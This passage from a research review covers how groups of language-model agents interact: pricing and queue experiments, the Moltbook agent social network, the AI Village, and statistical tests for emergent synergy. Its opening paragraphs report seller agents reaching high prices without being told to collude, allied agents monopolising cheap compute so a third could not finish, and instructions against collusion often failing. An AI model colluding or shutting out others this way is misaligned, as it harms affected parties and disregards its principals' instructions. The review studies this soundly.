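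With five runs per prompt, the differences could easily be due to chance. The count also does not establish that the sellers would have punished an undercutter, although Huang and colleagues' definition of collusion requires deviations to be unprofitable. The count does show that high prices can arise without an instruction to collude. But the sellers could discuss prices, so this is weaker evidence of silent coordination than the price wars among the earlier programs.

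In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had three agents queue for one computer. Each agent's job took ten hours in two stages, and only 20 hours were cheap. After finishing a stage, an agent could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent moved the third to the front, giving "Creating an ally" as one reason. It never moved the second. The third agent returned the favor in four trials. When the favor was free, the pair tended to use up all the cheap hours, and the second agent could not finish its job.

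For the two allies, this was successful reciprocity, which researchers hope to see in the donor game. A fee of $80 per favor limited the alliance to one exchange and reduced how often an agent was shut out. Across their experiments on competition, Huang and colleagues found that instructions to behave fairly or avoid collusion often failed when the rules still made unfair behavior or collusion profitable.

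## Norms and personas in online communities of agents

In the laboratory experiments on cooperation, researchers chose the models, wrote the prompts and set the payoffs. Moltbook, by contrast, is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, and thousands of people sent agents there with different models and instructions. The site may therefore show whether norms and stable personas arise without an experimenter. But researchers usually do not know which model wrote a post, what instructions it had, or whether a person wrote the post instead.

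### How Moltbook works

Moltbook copies the discussion site Reddit, with comments, upvotes and communities for different topics. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) report in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* that an owner points an agent to a public file of instructions, which the agent follows to register, and that the owner then typically confirms ownership of the agent with a post on another social network. Software activates the agent on a schedule, typically at intervals of four hours or more, according to Ning Li (2026) in *The Moltbook Illusion*. The agent then reads its feed and decides whether to post, comment or vote.

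Owners do not approve each post, but they can shape all of an agent's posts through the files they write for it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes these files, chiefly SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md, which cover the agent's beliefs, personality, posting rules and memory between sessions. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), some agents can also edit their own SOUL.md if the owner allows it.

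By January 31, Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. The security firm Wiz then found that the site's database was unprotected and that outsiders could post as any agent. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. The site went offline for about 44 hours. On March 10, Meta agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). It was still running in early August, when Kopteva made the last observations for *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026).

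### Warnings and complaints

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for warnings in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They counted a post as giving instructions if it contained words such as "run", "should" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. Replies to these posts were more likely than other replies to contain words of caution, such as "unsafe" or "risky". This is weak evidence of a norm, because a post on how to avoid unsafe software also counts as giving instructions, and a reply that agrees with it may repeat the word "unsafe". They also could not tell whether the warnings changed what anyone did.

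Complaints about spam provide better evidence. For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,044,201 posts from the site's first month, covering 148,335 agents. More than half were short blocks of code for creating and trading a digital token, and on February 9 these made up 96% of posts. In communities that had nothing to do with tokens, the researchers found 886 posts discussing the scheme, of which 305 were complaints. One agent objected that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Among these communities, at least one complaint appeared in 21 of the 30 that had discussed the spam after receiving it, and in 30 of the 60 that had discussed it without receiving any.

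These agents criticized others' conduct, sometimes on behalf of communities the spam had not reached. Their criticism would help readers if it reduced the spam. But a social norm in Bicchieri's sense also requires agents to expect something of each other, and a model might complain about a feed full of code regardless of what others thought. Feng and colleagues also found recurring types of post in 130 of 189 communities and called them norms. The token posts formed such types too, so a recurring type may be only a template that programs repeat.

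### Vocabulary and topics

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) make the most detailed case that Moltbook agents do not adapt to their community. Their data cover 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments up to February 8. They represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers and averaged the lists for each day. The daily averages soon became almost identical, but individual posts remained quite different from one another. New words and phrases kept replacing old ones.

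A stable average can arise without any influence between agents. Suppose agents keep drawing on the same mix of topics, and two random posts have an average cosine similarity of $s$. With $N$ posts a day, the similarity between two daily averages is roughly

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)/N}.$$

If $s$ is 0.1, this gives 0.53 for 10 posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. The daily averages would therefore have become more alike as the site grew, even if no agent had read another's posts.

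*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) followed the site for 18 weeks and found that the language in some communities became more uniform. But agents active in at least ten of those weeks showed no significant convergence in any of these communities. The change therefore seems to have come mainly from agents joining and leaving, although this test covered fewer agents and could have missed a small amount of adaptation.

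Shared authors also make communities look alike. Goyal and colleagues compared 73,899 posts and comments from five Moltbook communities with 189,838 from Reddit communities on the same topics. A classifier identified the right community for 60.3% of the Moltbook texts and 74.1% of the Reddit texts. But a third of the agents had posted in more than one of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. When the researchers left out those who had posted in more than one community, accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook and barely changed on Reddit.

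The results on change over time are mixed. Changes in a word's meaning in one period correlated with changes in the next, on average at 0.31 on Reddit and 0.62 on the Taiwanese bulletin board PTT. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.17 on Moltbook, no higher than expected if the periods were in random order (*p* = 0.41). However, Kopteva found that vocabulary was more alike at neighboring times than at randomly paired times. The feed therefore has some continuity, but agents responding separately to the same news could produce it.

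### Tests for influence

If agents learn from approval, their later posts should resemble their popular ones. To test this, Li, Li and Zhou took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then measured how the agent's next ten posts had moved relative to each group:

$$NP = (d'_{\text{low}} - d_{\text{low}}) - (d'_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{high}}).$$

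Here $d$ is the distance from the current ten posts to the low- or high-scoring group, and $d'$ is the distance from the next ten. If the distance to the high-scoring group falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the distance to the low-scoring group rises from 0.30 to 0.32, the result is 0.07. The actual results centered on zero, and shuffling the scores among the posts gave nearly identical results, so upvotes had no visible effect on content.

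Li, Li and Zhou also compared an agent's 20 posts before it commented on another post with its 20 posts afterward. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were. They used random posts from the same day as a control, since a news event could make two agents' writing more similar without either influencing the other. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend notable users or posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations.

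Feng and colleagues report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post. This is compatible with the other result, because an agent could post more without changing what it writes. However, it is only weak evidence that upvotes encourage posting. If the third of an agent's 20 posts happens to be the most popular, 85% of its posts come afterward, whether or not the upvotes had any effect. Early peaks like this would be common if posts attracted more votes in the site's first days.

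Most agents on Moltbook hardly engaged with each other. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, compared about 50,000 comments with the posts they appeared under and with ten random posts each. About 65% shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their own post. Agents can respond to each other, but only 5% of all comments on the site replied to another comment. These replies were more relevant. Only 27% shared no content words with the comment they answered, while 56% of comments made directly on posts shared none with the post.

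The site's design may explain part of this. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) found that most comments never received a direct reply, and that any replies usually arrived within seconds. Eziz notes that scheduling or the ranking of posts could cause this. An agent that wakes every four hours may never see an answer to its comment. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), which examined the software that assembles each agent's input, also reports that individual agents have no lasting social memory. In the laboratory, Alisch and colleagues changed agents' personalities by swapping their written memories, so agents that keep no record of an exchange have little chance of learning from it.

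Moltbook can still resemble a human community in its overall statistics. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analyzed over 4 million posts and found that, as on human sites, a few accounts produce much of the activity and posts lose attention over time. These patterns can arise without agents adopting each other's habits.

### Recognizable accounts

Individual accounts are often easy to recognize from their writing. In a test with 50 authors from each site, a classifier used by Goyal and colleagues identified the author of 89.6% of Moltbook texts and 45.8% of Reddit texts. Using only eight features of style, such as sentence length and the frequency of questions, it identified the author of 48.6% of Moltbook texts and 14.7% of Reddit texts. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Some Moltbook accounts had extreme styles, which probably made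 them easier to identify than a typical agent.

Ning Li reached nearly the opposite conclusion, because posts by the same account had very little similarity to each other. But that measure compares what posts are about, and an author can write about many subjects in the same style. Both results may therefore be correct, if agents on Moltbook have a consistent style without consistent interests.

An agent's public profile reveals little about what it posts. Feng and colleagues counted how often a post or comment matched its author's self-description more closely than 95% of random pairings did. The expected rate by chance is 5%, and they found 5.8% for posts and 11.0% for comments. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the vocabulary of profiles and posts overlaps by only 2.3%, but this measure is bound to be low when a profile is much shorter than its author's combined posts. If a profile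 has 20 different words and the posts have 1,000, the overlap cannot exceed 2%. The profile is also separate from the SOUL.md file, which may determine an agent's style but which researchers usually cannot see.

### Human authors

The stories that made Moltbook famous are the least reliable evidence of emergence. In the first days, agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism and to plan a secret language. Ning Li used the timing of 226,938 posts over two weeks to try to determine who was behind such posts. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it will make them less even. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.30.

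Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). None of six viral themes, including the religion and the secret language, started with a clearly autonomous account.

*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting indicates automation but argues that irregular posting does not prove human involvement. An agent's posting may also be irregular because it wakes when another agent mentions it, retries after an error, or goes silent when its owner's laptop shuts down. So the 54.8% figure does not measure how many accounts people were steering. Regular timing also does not show who chose the content, since an owner can specify it in advance.

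Li mainly checked the method against the shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concluded that people had returned first. But Li also found an unusually high share of regular accounts in the first days after the restart, and attributed this to automated agents needing no manual setup. The two explanations conflict, so the shutdown supports the method less than Li suggests.

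Other evidence of human control does not depend on this method. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all on one day, and their comments on the same post were typically 12 seconds apart. People staged the viral post about a secret language by exploiting the site's weak security, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*.

Some apparent slang came at least partly from the site itself. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of content used the phrase "my human" or similar language about owners. The instruction file that agents read had suggested they "share something you helped your human with today".

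### The AI Village

AI Digest's AI Village, a smaller experiment, gives a closer look at how agents work together. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies each use a computer with internet access and talk in a group chat. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the agents receive open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. The public can watch them and read the history.

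The agents have developed a routine for coping with limited memory. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that they use their Google and GitHub accounts to leave handoff notes and lessons for later versions of themselves. The notes help them continue unfinished work but can also spread mistakes, because other agents may rely on a false one. GPT-5.4 wrote in the village that an outdated note "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later."

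The routine may not have come from interaction. Handoff notes are common in software work, so the models' training data probably included them, and such notes would be useful even to an agent working alone. Newcomers copying a format used only in the village would be better evidence of a group norm.

In November 2025 the village's goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. According to a summary in AI Digest's log, over 11 days the agents spent most of their time on login problems and errors putting the game online, and sent more than 120 marketing emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which includes a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. Most of the problems it describes involve basic computer work rather than cooperation, and newer models might avoid them.

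### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Several explanations compete with social influence, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Alternative explanation | What it could account for | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote or requested the posts | Viral stories and coordinated campaigns | Agents whose owners cannot intervene |
| Persona files | Stable styles and resistance to change | The same model with the files swapped |
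| A shared underlying model | Similar wording in different accounts | Copies of the same agents that never interact |
| Forum text in the training data | Complaints about spam, familiar community roles | A site with arbitrary rules that no human forum uses |

The social network Chirper.ai comes close to the first comparison. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that users cannot control an agent after creating it. During the period studied, the site ran mainly on Claude 3.7, so differences between models were probably small. But users still wrote the initial descriptions, and the shared model could make agents behave alike even if they didn't influence each other.

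Researchers can test for influence in existing records by shuffling reply threads. They would randomly reassign comments among posts from the same day and community, which keeps the authors and topics but removes the link between each comment and the post it answered. If an agent's later posts are no more similar to the posts it answered than to those it was assigned in the shuffle, there is no sign of influence. Comparing posts within a community is better than using any post from the same day, because agents may choose communities that already match their interests.

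Shuffling cannot show what the agents would have done alone. To find that out, researchers could run two copies of the same group of agents, with identical models and files, and let the agents interact in only one. Suppose the average similarity between agents' posts rises from 0.30 to 0.40 in the interacting group and from 0.30 to 0.38 in the isolated group. Interaction would then account for only 0.02 of the 0.10 increase.

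A third group could read a recording of the live feed without being able to affect it. If these agents complained about spam as often as the interacting agents, the complaints would be a reaction to what the agents read. If agents complained more after others had supported earlier complaints, and the spammers then posted less, that would be much stronger evidence of a norm.

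## Statistical tests for emergence in groups of agents

Comparing a group of interacting agents with an identical group of isolated ones shows whether interaction changed their behavior. It does not show whether the group became more than the sum of its members, because agents that merely copy each other also change. Riedl and Rosas count behavior as emergent only if it involves synergy, and they set out three statistical tests for it. All three measure what information the agents' present states provide about the future, and whether any of that information is available only by considering agents together.

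### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The tests build on mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. With two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, it gives the total they reveal about a target $Y$ but not how they divide it. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the total into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

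Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, unique information (Un) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together.

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent random bits and $Y$ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. As with the two coin tosses in the first section, neither bit alone gives any information about $Y$, but together they determine it, so the 1 bit of information they provide about $Y$ is all synergy. Now suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two copies of one random bit, and $Y$ is that bit. Either copy alone determines $Y$ and the other adds no information, so there is 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy.

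Most cases are less clear. The information from $X_1$ alone equals $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_1$, and the information from $X_2$ alone equals $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$. Together with the total, this gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy. Only the balance between synergy and redundancy is the same under every definition:

$$\text{Syn} - \text{Red} = I(X_1, X_2; Y) - I(X_1; Y) - I(X_2; Y).$$

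It is +1 for the exclusive-or and −1 for the copies.

### Three tests for a group

The pairwise test looks for synergy between two agents. The sources are the states of agents $i$ and $j$ at time $t$, and the target is the pair's joint state $\ell$ steps later:

$$\text{Syn}\big(X_{i,t},\, X_{j,t};\; (X_{i,t+\ell},\, X_{j,t+\ell})\big) > 0.$$

Researchers compute this for every pair and take the median. They do not have to decide in advance what the group as a whole is doing.

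The other two tests need a group signal $V$, a quantity calculated from all the agents' states, such as their average position. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, proposed the unique-information criterion:

$$\text{Un}(V_t;\, X_{t+\ell} \mid X_t) > 0.$$

The signal must contain information about the agents' future that no single agent's present state contains. It is calculated from those states, so it cannot contain more information than all of them together. This test follows the definition most closely and needs the most data. For example, ten agents that can each be in one of two states have 1,024 joint states and over a million possible transitions between them.

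The practical criterion is much easier to compute. It compares how well the signal predicts itself with the sum of how well each agent predicts it:

$$\Psi = I(V; V') - \big[\, I(X_1; V') + \dots + I(X_n; V') \,\big].$$

Here $V$ is the signal now, $V'$ is the signal $\ell$ steps later, and $X_1$ to $X_n$ are the agents' present states.

Rosas and colleagues proved that a positive score implies emergence in their sense under any redundancy measure with a few basic properties.

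One of their examples shows what the pairwise test can miss. Suppose three agents hold one bit each. At every step the bits are random, except that their parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) stays the same with 90% probability. The current parity gives 0.53 bits of information about the next parity, while a single agent's bit gives none, so the practical score is 0.53. The pairwise test gives 0, because the future bits of any two agents are completely random.

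Testing every combination of agents is not feasible for larger groups. The decomposition has four parts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and nearly 8 million for six.

### Rival measures of redundancy

The pairwise test depends on how researchers define redundancy. A common choice, minimum mutual information, is the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources separately provide about $Y$. Suppose each source is a random bit and $Y$ is 1 only if both are 1. The sources together provide 0.81 bits of information about $Y$ and each alone provides 0.31, so this definition gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also work through a definition based on what someone could disclose about $Y$ without revealing either source, which gives 0.31 bits of synergy for the same case.

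The choice of redundancy measure can determine whether a test finds any synergy. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each keeps its own random bit from one step to the next. Each agent then reveals one bit of their joint future, and together they reveal both. Minimum mutual information compares only amounts, so it treats 1 bit as redundant, even though the agents reveal different bits and it seems natural to call both unique information. No unique information is left, and because the parts must add up to 2 bits, the remaining bit is counted as synergy. The pairwise test would therefore find synergy between two independent agents.

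Williams and Beer's original measure gives the same result. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) objected that this measure does not fully capture redundancy, and proposed a geometric alternative. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Some theorists defend the result for the two independent bits. Several requirements that each sound reasonable contradict one another, so no measure can satisfy them all. The problems grow with more sources. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, showed that one well-motivated split for two sources does not extend to more sources without producing negative amounts of information.

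The practical criterion avoids the choice of measure, but agents that ignore each other can pass it too. Suppose ten agents move independently along a line, and each agent's position has a correlation of 0.9 with its position at the next step. If the positions are normally distributed, the group's average gives 1.20 bits of information about the next average, and each agent's position gives 0.06. The score is about 0.59. The group has synergy in the formal sense, because an observer needs all ten positions to know the average, but no agent has affected another.

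### Null models and bias correction

Estimates of mutual information from small samples also tend to be too high. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins together twice. A quarter of the time, each coin lands once on heads and once on tails, so each seems to predict the other perfectly and the estimate is 1 bit. The rest of the time the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the coins are independent and the true value is 0. The error shrinks with more observations and grows with more possible states. If two agents have two states each, their joint future has four possible states, and an estimate from 20 rounds of data would be too high by roughly 0.3 bits on average.

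Researchers correct for this with a null model, a version of the data with the effect of interest removed. They shuffle the data, compute the same score, and repeat this perhaps 200 times. If the score is 0.40 bits for the real data and the median score is 0.32 bits for the shuffled data, the bias-corrected score is 0.08 bits. The share of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one gives a p-value.

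The corrected score depends on what the shuffling preserves. With the two agents that each keep their own bit, shifting one agent's history relative to the other's preserves both habits, so the shuffled data contain the same false synergy and the correction removes it. Putting the rounds in random order destroys the habits, so the shuffled data lack the false synergy and the correction leaves it in the score.

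Comparisons between groups need a further correction, because the balance of synergy and redundancy changes with the total amount of information. In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a target is the sum of two sources plus random noise. When the noise variance is 1, synergy makes up 1.12 of the 2 bits of information that the sources provide about the target. When the variance is 100, synergy makes up only 0.03 of 0.10 bits, although the sources combine in the same way. To correct for this, they generate many random systems with the same total information and report where the real system ranks among them.

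### The number-guessing experiment

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the pairwise test and the practical criterion to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The agents could not talk, see each other's guesses or find out how many others there were. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

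The task is hard because identical agents cannot solve it unless the hidden number is a multiple of ten. If the number is 137, ten guesses of 13 are too low and ten guesses of 14 are too high. Agents that all react to the feedback the same way go back and forth between the two. To succeed, some agents have to guess higher than others, for example with seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt described the game and recommended always guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third used personas and told agents to think about what the others might guess. The group signal was the group's error, the difference between the total and the hidden number. For the main analysis, Riedl sorted guesses and errors into high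 and low. The p-values in the table come from tests of whether the bias-corrected scores are above zero.

| Measure | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Information from three agents about the next group error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p < 0.001 |
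| Pairwise synergy with three categories, time trends removed | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.99 |
| Pairwise synergy with three categories, compared with simple agents | p = 1.00 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.025 |

The main tests found synergy even with the plain prompt. But the states of three agents carried significant information about the group's next error only with the prompt to think about other agents, which Riedl interprets as stable coordination. The three agents' states together carried no more information than those of the best two, so this stability came from agents aligning with each other rather than from three-way synergy. Agents prompted to think about others also differed most consistently in how high they guessed.

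Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, so stable coordination did not clearly help the groups succeed. Riedl then tested whether synergy or redundancy predicted success. Neither did alone, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy multiplies the effect of a unit of synergy on the odds of success by about 1.27. This fits the task, since agents have to pursue the same total while making different guesses.

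The evidence for this combination is modest. Riedl assigned the prompts at random but could not do the same for synergy, so something else may have caused both the synergy and the success. The analysis used only the first ten rounds, to compare groups over the same length of time. It left out the roughly 23% of groups that had finished by then, and Riedl reweighted the rest to compensate. A separate estimate of whether thinking about others improved success by increasing synergy was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

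### How much depends on the analysis

Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the practical criterion at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The very small p-values come from slightly raised scores across hundreds of groups. Such scores can be good evidence of a general tendency, but they do not show that any particular group is emergent.

The pairwise results are less reliable. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed steady trends over time, the groups given the plain and persona prompts showed synergy, but those prompted to think about others did not. The results reversed when Riedl compared the agents with simple programs that always guess the midpoint. Riedl considers this the stricter comparison because it removes patterns that agents would produce by following the shared feedback. If so, the pairwise synergy under the plain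 prompt may not involve coordination. The practical criterion stayed positive across all the groups in a similar comparison.

Shared feedback matters because the software adds up the agents' guesses and tells every agent whether the total is too high. The next error therefore depends on the whole group, even if no agent considers the others. Riedl and Rosas similarly distinguish behavior that involves many parts at once from a mechanism that does so, and synergy in the data shows only that the behavior is present.

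Agents' habits could also account for some of the synergy. Riedl's main text describes one null model as preserving each agent's own dynamics, but the appendix describes it as rearranging blocks of two rounds for all agents at once. That would break up longer habits and leave some false synergy in the corrected scores. Removing steady trends beforehand reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Riedl used Williams and Beer's redundancy measure and checked the results with minimum mutual information, but both give positive synergy scores for two agents that ignore each other. Riedl and Rosas later published reporting guidelines that recommend a second measure from a different family, which could give a different result from the first.

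The prompts also supplied part of the coordination. The one about thinking of others instructed agents to consider whether the rest were guessing high or low and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group. The effort to play different roles was therefore prompted, but the prompt did not specify which agent should guess high, so the division of roles is a better candidate for emergence. The mix of personas in a group had no detectable effect on its success or synergy.

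Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 235B also showed signs of synergy and solved between 51% and 75% of games, depending on the prompt. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14%. Qwen3 often got stuck trying to reconcile the recommended strategy with feedback that seemed contradictory, until Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess after reconsidering more than once. The earlier stability result on the three-agent measure did not hold for Qwen3, whose agents showed no significant stability.

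### Groups in consensus

A group in complete agreement scores badly on these tests. Suppose ten agents always use the same letter as each other, and at each step the whole group has a 90% chance of keeping its letter and a 10% chance of switching to the only alternative. The group's current letter provides 0.53 bits of information about its next letter, and each agent's letter provides the same 0.53 bits. The practical criterion subtracts this amount once for each agent, which gives 0.53 − 5.31 = −4.78.

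A negative score does not rule out emergence, because redundancy can hide synergy. In simulations of ten flocking birds, Rosas and colleagues found positive scores when the birds kept a moderate distance from each other, but negative ones when they circled in a tight group. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for the repeated subtraction. The simplest version adds back the information that all $n$ members share:

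$$\Psi_{\text{corrected}} = \Psi + (n-1)\,\text{Red}.$$

This raised the average score of the tight flocks from −1.39 to 0.66. For real schools of ten fish, the score rose from about 0 to 0.98.

The correction again requires choosing a redundancy measure. Sas and colleagues used the smallest amount of information that any member provides about the group signal, which can count separate contributions as shared. With this measure, the correction would raise the score for the ten independently moving agents from 0.59 to 1.14, although they share no information. The corrected scores for flocks and fish may therefore be too high.

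For the ten agents in complete agreement, the corrected score is exactly 0, because the correction removes the penalty and there is no synergy to measure. If a convention never changes, every measure also gives 0 within a single group, because the letter does not vary. Across groups that settled on different letters, the players' choices are purely redundant.

The shared names in the naming game therefore fail the synergy criterion even when interaction produced them, and the independent agents in the earlier example pass it without interacting, so neither definition can replace the other. Riedl and Rosas list differentiation as a requirement for synergy, since identical or perfectly synchronized parts can provide only redundant information. Their criterion suits tasks like number guessing, where members have to contribute different things, but it is a poor test for conventions, which require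 everyone to do the same thing. Redundancy can also be useful, because a group whose members all know the shared word keeps it when one of them leaves.

Whether a convention involves synergy while it forms depends on which outcome researchers try to predict, even when the behavior is the same. Suppose two players choose between Q and M at random, and each then keeps its letter after a match and switches after a mismatch, as Llama-3.1 agents nearly always did. If researchers predict whether a player switches, the two letters provide 1 bit of synergy, because the player switches only when the letters differ (an exclusive-or). But the player's next letter is always the partner's current one, so if researchers predict the next letter instead, the partner's choice provides 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy.

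Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not specify the target, the group signal, the time step or what counts as a part. Researchers should therefore choose these before seeing the results and check whether reasonable alternatives give the same answer. For a convention, comparing the group with isolated copies is more informative, because it can show that interaction produced the agreement even without synergy.
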